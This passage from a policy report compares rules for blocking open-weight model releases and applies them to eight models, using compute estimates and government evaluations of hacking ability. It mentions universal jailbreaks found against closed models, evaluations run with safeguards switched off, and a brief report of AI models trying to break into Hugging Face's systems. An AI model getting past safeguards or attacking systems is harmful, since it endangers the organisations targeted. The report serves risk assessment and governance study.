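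If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove dangerous abilities, according to *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), by the technology desk of the Chinese outlet Phoenix (凤凰网科技). It is unclear how firmly DeepSeek is committed to this policy. On 4 December, one day after publication, 观察者网 noticed that the document had disappeared from the company's website, and relied on copies saved by others. DeepSeek may have removed it as a routine correction or because it changed its mind.

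### Which rules can stop a release

| Rule | What brings a model under it | What the developer must do | Who could stop publication of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Test the model, reduce risks, report incidents | The Commission |
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report and, if large, follow a risk framework | Nobody directly |
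| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report and, if large, follow a framework and pay for audits | The Secretary of Commerce, if the risk is imminent |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Compute worth over $100 million, in a hosted service with high revenue | Be able to shut the system down | Nobody |
| DeepSeek's policy | Being a candidate for release, with a tier for each risk area | Test without service safeguards and, from L2, get approval | DeepSeek |

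The EU has the broadest power already in law. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model. A recall would remove a hosted model from the European market, but if the weights had been published, it could take down only the official copies. The Commission can best prevent harm from an open-weight model by acting after the notification, which may arrive during training, and before the release.

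Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could apply to particular "channels of access", so the Secretary could forbid a company to publish the weights but let it keep selling the model as a hosted service. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days and could be renewed. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

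Whether the Secretary could use this power against an ordinary open-weight release depends on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Under a literal reading, only the risk has to be present, and the disaster could be years away. Greenblatt estimates that releasing a certain kind of model would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. Under that reading, this risk might be enough to justify an order if officials considered it foreseeable and material. A court might instead decide that "imminent" requires a disaster that is likely to happen soon, which would rule out most orders against open weights.

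The order also has to come before strangers download the weights, because it would not bind those who already had them. It would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would automatically cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid it by distilling the model into a smaller one.

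Large developers would have to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, usually every three months, which might give the Secretary some warning before a release. A developer outside the United States might send nothing, and an American order would be hard to enforce against it. The decision to release a Chinese open-weight model would probably still rest with the company or the Chinese government, so DeepSeek's voluntary tiers could matter more than the American bill.

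## Which actual releases would each definition have allowed?

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and PauseAI's definition would each have blocked all eight open-weight releases compared here. A limit set at a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run would have blocked only Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is the oldest of the eight and probably the least capable. The two capability limits would have allowed the 2024 and 2025 releases, but it is unclear whether they would have allowed the 2026 models because the relevant test results are limited or missing.

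### How the rules apply

"Block" means that the developer could not have published the weights when it did if the rule had been in force. The five rules are:

- a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which MIRI proposed for training and which serves here as a release rule
- PauseAI's definition, which covers a model with more than 10¹² parameters, more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training, or more ability than GPT-4 (since February 2025, a score above 86% on the MMLU exam)
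- a relative limit, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run
- an absolute capability limit at OpenAI's High level in biology or hacking
- a marginal-risk limit, which blocks a model that would clearly add to the help attackers can get from models they can already download

PauseAI would exempt a model that someone could guarantee to be safe, but no developer has offered such a guarantee for any of the eight.

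The capability limits require more interpretation. An OpenAI committee decides which models are High, but only for OpenAI's own models. For this report, then, a release fails the absolute limit if it performs roughly as well in tests as a closed model that OpenAI has treated as High. OpenAI sometimes treats a model as High as a precaution, which makes the limit fairly strict. Under the marginal-risk limit, an advance counts only if the model is strong enough for the difference to matter to an attacker.

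### How much compute the models took

The table applies the usual formula, 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

| Model | Weights published | Total parameters | Sum | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ for the base model |
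| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 117 billion | No published token count | About 5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 744 billion | 6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion | At least 6.8 × 10²⁴, if it shares GLM-5's base |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 6 × 104 billion × perhaps 16 to 33 trillion | Perhaps 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ |
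| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | About 2.8 trillion | Kimi K3 plus further training | More than Kimi K3 |

The figures for three of the models come from their developers' reports, *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *GLM-5* (2026). *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) lists the parameter counts of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1. Meta and DeepSeek reported the token counts for those two.

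The sum leaves out R1's reinforcement learning, which cost about $294,000, compared with $5.576 million for the base model, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). If a dollar bought the same number of operations in both stages, reinforcement learning added about 5% and brought the total to roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's figure of 4 × 10²⁴ is a little higher.

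The figure for gpt-oss is MIRI's estimate, which can be roughly checked against the 2.1 million H100 hours OpenAI reported using. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, those hours come to 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and at 10¹⁵ they come to 7.6 × 10²⁴, so the model's training compute was very likely under 10²⁵ FLOP.

Z.AI published parameter and token counts for GLM-5 but apparently not for GLM-5.2. *RealCLI* (2026), a study of coding agents, says GLM-5.3 is built on a base of 743 billion parameters and attributes its gains over GLM-5.2 to later training. That suggests all three models share a base. GLM-5.2 would need 46% more compute than GLM-5's base to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

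Kimi K3's training compute is the hardest to estimate because Moonshot's model card gives its active parameters (104 billion) but not its token count. K3 passes 10²⁵ FLOP if Moonshot trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens. It probably did, since Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion a year earlier and V4-Pro on 33 trillion.

### The verdicts

An (E) marks a verdict that depends on an estimate of compute or of an exam score. A (T) marks one that depends on tests that were missing, incomplete or done later.

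| Release | 10²⁴ FLOP | PauseAI | A tenth of the largest run | Absolute capability | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Block | Block | Block | Allow (T) | Allow (T) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Block | Block | Allow (E) | Allow (T) | Allow (T) |
| Kimi K2 | Block | Block | Allow (E) | Allow (T) | Allow (T) |
| gpt-oss-120b | Block (E) | Block | Allow (E) | Allow | Allow |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Block | Block | Allow (E) | Unclear (T) | Allow (T) |
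| GLM-5.2 | Block (E) | Block (E) | Allow (E) | Block (T) | Unclear (T) |
| Kimi K3 | Block (E) | Block | Allow (E) | Block (T) | Block (T) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Block (E) | Block | Allow (E) | Block (T) | Unclear (T) |

The estimates behind the 10²⁴ column could be badly wrong without changing any of its results, since even Kimi K2 used three times the limit. To stay under it, Moonshot would have had to train K3 on fewer than 1.6 trillion tokens, a tenth of the number used for K2.

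PauseAI's definition leads to the same results, for several reasons. Llama meets the compute condition, and Kimi K2, V4-Pro and the two later Kimi models meet the parameter condition. R1, gpt-oss and GLM-5.2 meet neither and are covered only because of their capabilities. R1 scored about 91% on MMLU and gpt-oss 90%, by their developers' figures. GLM-5.2 almost certainly scored above the 86% threshold too, because even the earlier GLM-5 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 in Z.AI's tests.

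### Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1

Llama 3.1 405B took about 11 times as much compute to train as R1. A release limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have blocked Llama in July 2024 and allowed R1 six months later, although R1 was much better at science and mathematics. On the GPQA science exam, Llama scored about 51% and R1 scored 71.5%. A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 also beat Llama, with 59.1%.

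Two design choices explain most of the difference in compute and ability. Llama uses all its parameters for every token, while R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. DeepSeek also taught R1 to reason at length, in a training stage that cost about $294,000.

The low price of that stage partly supports the compute limit's result for Llama. If reasoning costs so little to add, part of the risk of publishing a large base model is that someone will add it later. The same training would cost more on Llama, because the number of operations scales with active parameters. Llama has 11 times as many as R1, so the bill might be about $3.2 million, which a company or a government could easily afford. DeepSeek itself trained a smaller, 70-billion-parameter Llama on R1's outputs. A test of Llama in July 2024 could therefore have been accurate and still have missed abilities that a new method made cheap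 to add by January 2025.

The relative limit also separates these two models, but narrowly. When Meta published Llama, the largest known run was probably Google's Gemini Ultra, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A tenth of that is 5 × 10²⁴, so the rule covers Llama but not R1. If the estimate for Gemini Ultra was too high and Llama was the largest run, the limit falls to 3.8 × 10²⁴. R1 is then under the limit at 3.5 × 10²⁴ but over it at MIRI's figure of 4 × 10²⁴, and outsiders can't estimate compute precisely enough to tell which is right.

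The estimates stopped mattering in July 2025, when Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, raised the line to 5 × 10²⁵. A new model with the same compute as Llama would then have been legal to publish. No later model in the table comes near the line. Kimi K3 would have needed 80 trillion training tokens to reach it, and any 2026 run larger than Grok 4's would have raised the line further.

Both capability limits would have allowed the two models, though the evidence is incomplete. Meta ran trials in which volunteers planned imaginary biological or chemical attacks, and found that access to Llama made no significant difference. DeepSeek published no such tests with R1. The best evidence on R1 is OpenAI's gpt-oss study from August 2025, which found that an updated R1 with a web browser did slightly worse on average in biology than a closed model OpenAI considered below High. The original R1 was presumably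 no more dangerous, but this result was not available when it was released in January.

### Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

Kimi K2 exceeds PauseAI's threshold of 10¹² parameters by about 4%, but its training compute was less than a third of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. *Kimi K2* rounds the parameter count to 1 trillion, which leaves it unclear whether the model has "more than" 10¹² parameters. ArXivIQ's summary of the Kimi K3 technical report gives a more exact figure of 1.04 trillion.

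A developer could easily avoid the parameter condition with a model like K2. Nearly all of K2's parameters are in its experts, so removing about one expert in twenty would bring the total below 1 trillion. The model would still use the same number of experts for each token and might lose very little ability. PauseAI's definition would still cover K2 because of its exam score.

The evidence on K2's dangerous abilities comes mainly from tests of its successor, Kimi K2 Thinking, which was trained to reason. CAISI found that model only modestly better at hacking than an earlier DeepSeek model, and still behind GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which were already old. The original K2 was weaker than its successor, so it was very unlikely to be at High in hacking. In biology, K2 did about as well as the fine-tuned gpt-oss on one of OpenAI's tests.

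V4-Pro shows how much a compute limit can depend on which training is counted. Its main training run comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 97% of both PauseAI's compute condition and the EU threshold. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a good deal of further training, in which DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, programming and other fields, then used them as teachers for a single final model. If this added about 3% to the total, V4-Pro would reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Later training added about 5% for R1. A regulator would also have to decide whether the specialists' training counts towards the final model's total.

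The smaller model in the same family, V4-Flash, has 13 billion active parameters and took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. DeepSeek found that V4-Flash reached GPT-5.2's level on reasoning tests when it ran for longer, though it did worse on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks. A 10²⁵ FLOP limit that blocked V4-Pro would still let DeepSeek release V4-Flash, and an attacker who needed reasoning more than knowledge would lose little.

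V4-Pro's absolute capability verdict is unclear because testers examined its hacking ability, but there are no comparable tests in biology. AISI found it level with Claude Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks and weaker on simulated networks, which probably puts it below High in hacking. It could still be at High in biology, since DeepSeek put it ahead of GPT-5.2 on general reasoning. The marginal verdict is easier to reach because DeepSeek found V4-Pro on a par with the leading open-weight models at agent tasks.

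Neither capability limit accounts for price, although by AISI's figures Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much as V4-Pro on tasks both models always solved. A marginal-risk limit could count a lower price as added risk, but then the baseline would have to include the price of every earlier model.

### GLM-5.2 and the tests by SaferAI

Results from two groups of testers support a stricter verdict on GLM-5.2 than its compute would suggest. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, citing a TechCrunch article, reports that the nonprofit SaferAI tested the model on hacking and biology and placed it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible military use, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish testing it on hacking.

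The refusals are weak evidence of what either model can do, but they affect the comparison. SaferAI had no complete hacking score for Opus 4.7, so its estimate of the gap to that model must rest partly on other evidence. The news report gives no scores or list of tasks, so the estimate of "a few months" is hard to check.

AISI's results are more detailed and support the same conclusion. On its narrow hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had treated as High in hacking as a precaution. If SaferAI's result is right, GLM-5.2 is more capable in biology than the closed models of July 2025, when OpenAI treated a product as High in that field. On this evidence, GLM-5.2 fails the absolute limit in both fields, though the case is not overwhelming. On the simulated company network, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled, and nobody has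 shown that it could guide a real novice through laboratory work.

It is less clear whether a marginal-risk definition would have allowed GLM-5.2. It was the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but on narrow tasks it was only about one generation of Claude ahead of V4-Pro, which people could already download. The answer also depends on whether the baseline includes closed models. SaferAI's experience with Opus 4.7 suggests that an ordinary attacker can't simply buy the same help, in which case GLM-5.2 did add to what attackers could do. But the safety group FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on almost any subject. The more closed models attackers can jailbreak, the less an open release adds, at least until the companies fix the flaws.

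### Kimi K3 and the British and American assessment

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight model when Moonshot published it. It was also close to the best closed models at ordinary work, and came second to Claude Fable 5 on one test of office tasks. AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of its hacking ability on 23 July 2026, a week after the hosted launch and four days before Moonshot released the weights.

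CAISI (2026) describes two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws found since 2023 in Chrome's V8 component. The model receives one of these flaws and tries to turn it into a working attack. It gets credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program, through reading and changing its memory, to running code of the attacker's choice. The second test, The Last Ones, is the simulated network that AISI had already used for GLM-5.2. K3 had ten attempts at it, each of up to 100 million tokens. The testers switched off the leading American models' outer safeguards, so the scores measure what those models can do rather than what customers can get from them.

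| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws on which the model ran its own code, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | Not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 was therefore far behind the leaders but clearly ahead of the best earlier open-weight model. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

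K3's one complete attack in ten attempts deserves more attention than its average results. It is weak evidence about the true success rate, which could be under 1% or over 40%. But if the rate is 10% and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 22 times has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Before K3, only four publicly released models had completed the attack, all of them closed. CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. Real companies would usually be harder targets than the test network, which has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers built in for the attacker.

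K3 looks more capable in Moonshot's own tests, which ArXivIQ summarises. The model found 16 previously unknown flaws in open-source software and produced working exploits in a quarter of the tasks that involved taking control of an operating system's kernel. When it failed, it often stopped one step short of a complete attack, got stuck in fruitless debugging, or submitted its work without checking it. More training could plausibly correct these failures, since they partly reflect a lack of persistence.

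A model "well below the leading models" can still exceed an absolute limit. K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both government tests, so if GLM-5.2 exceeds the limit for hacking, K3 does too, however far ahead the American models are. Published biology tests might have strengthened the case for or against allowing K3's release, but the two governments tested only hacking.

K3 is also the clearest example of a release that the marginal-risk limit would have blocked, because it made something available for download that had not been before. But by September, people could download GLM-5.3, which could build complete exploits, so K3 would no longer have stood out. Under this limit, Moonshot might have had to wait only about five or six weeks to release K3, without changing the model.

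The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers an explanation for why K3 is worse at hacking than its general ability would suggest. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so the outputs of its Fable model would contain plenty of programming but very little hacking. If Moonshot distilled Fable, as the White House alleged, K3 would have learned much more about programming than about hacking. In that case, a closed company's safeguards made a competitor's open-weight model less dangerous, and neither compute nor general test scores would reveal this. The explanation fits the scores but is a guess, and Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking.

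K3 also gives some idea of how quickly a compute count goes out of date. Moonshot measured K3's methods as 2.5 times as efficient as those it used for K2 a year earlier. If K3 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a model built with K2's methods would have needed about 5 × 10²⁵ to match it. A 2.5-fold gain in a year is near the older threefold estimate and well below Ho's best guess of tenfold, although it covers only Moonshot's main training stage.

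Once the weights were out, there was little for a regulator to act on. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* on the day of release that one marketplace already offered the model from seven providers. The licence requires large hosting businesses to reach an agreement with Moonshot, which protects the company's income but won't deter a criminal. At one byte per parameter, the file would take up 2.8 terabytes. Moonshot stores most of the parameters more compactly, which reduces the file to 1.56 terabytes, still more than 16 H100 chips can hold in memory.

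### gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro

OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only one of the eight releases whose developer published worst-case test results before releasing the weights, so it passes both capability limits without a (T). The compute rules still lead to different outcomes for it, and the 10²⁴ limit blocks it because its training compute was about five times that limit.

AsiaOne reports that Moonshot presented Kimi K3.1 Pro as its most capable model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Even after filtering, it was better than K3 at writing exploits, so it exceeds the absolute limit if K3 does. Whether it passes the marginal test depends on how it compares with GLM-5.3, and nobody has published that comparison.

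### What people said about the releases

A definition can block a release without implying that the model is dangerous. The rule Scher and colleagues propose would stop anyone from training a new R1 or gpt-oss, but they have not argued that publishing either one was a disaster.

Both sides of the argument about GLM-5.2 relied on principles without saying where a limit should be. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos said that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", and that a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital can't. Taken literally, this is an absolute capability limit, but it doesn't specify which abilities count as dangerous or whether GLM-5.2 has them. Clem Delangue runs Hugging Face, whose staff used GLM-5.2 to help defend its systems when OpenAI models tried to break into them in July 2026. He replied that a system able to stop one such attack can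 stop millions more, which Papadatos thought was overstated. None of the five rules counts this kind of help in a release's favour. Greenblatt's approach does weigh benefits, and it might favour publishing GLM-5.2 even if the model had crossed the biology threshold.

AISI and CAISI took no position on whether Moonshot should publish K3. Before they reported, Moonshot had already promised to release the weights, and it did so on the date it had set. The White House complained about copying, which none of the five rules covers. Lambert thought that even Claude Mythos, a stronger model, would do little harm if people could download it that July, which implies that K3 was safe enough to publish.

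Amodei's position would probably have delayed K3's release whatever its test results. By 27 July the two governments had published a preliminary assessment of the model's cyber risk, but his position would also have required tests for biological and alignment risks before the weights were released.

The industry letter came out three days before K3's weights. If its standard of "real and demonstrated harms" had been applied on the day of each release, it would very likely have allowed all eight models, because weights can do little harm before people have them.

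Moonshot said it aimed not to extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability with K3.1 Pro. This amounts to a marginal-risk limit with closed models in the baseline. K3.1 Pro meets that limit if Moonshot is right that closed models were still ahead. A company could also meet it while releasing the most dangerous open-weight model to date, as long as closed models were more capable.

### Which verdicts change when a threshold moves

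| Change to the rule | Effect on the verdicts |
|---|---|
| Raise the fixed limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP | Allows R1, Kimi K2, gpt-oss and probably GLM-5.2, with V4-Pro too close to call |
| Raise it again to 10²⁶ FLOP | Allows all eight |
| Remove the ability condition from PauseAI's definition | Allows R1, gpt-oss and probably GLM-5.2 |
| Widen the relative limit from a factor of 10 to a factor of 32 | Blocks R1, and perhaps Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro |
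| Raise the absolute limit from High to Critical | Probably allows GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro as far as hacking is concerned |
| Make the developer rule out High before release | Blocks everything except gpt-oss |
| Include closed models in the marginal-risk baseline | Allows Kimi K3, unless the baseline counts only help that gets past safeguards |

Five of the eight models fall between 3 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, so small changes to the fixed limit within that range are especially likely to change which models it allows. A limit of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would probably allow GLM-5.2 and block V4-Pro, although AISI found GLM-5.2 better at hacking.

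Widening the relative limit would do little to allow the newer models. At a factor of 32, with Grok 4 as the largest run, the limit is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. K3 is over it if Moonshot trained it on more than about 25 trillion tokens. But if any company had completed a run larger than about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2026, K3 would be under the limit even if it was trained on as many tokens as V4-Pro. Companies rarely disclose such figures, so Moonshot might not have known whether it was allowed to release K3.

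Under the absolute limit, the result depends as much on who has the burden of proof as on where the limit is set. If testers had to prove that a model had reached High, GLM-5.2 and K3 might both pass, since the case against them rests on comparisons with models that OpenAI rated High as a precaution. If developers had to prove that a model was below High, R1 and Kimi K2 would have failed along with the 2026 models. R1 and Kimi K2 were probably below High, but neither developer had published tests that could show it.
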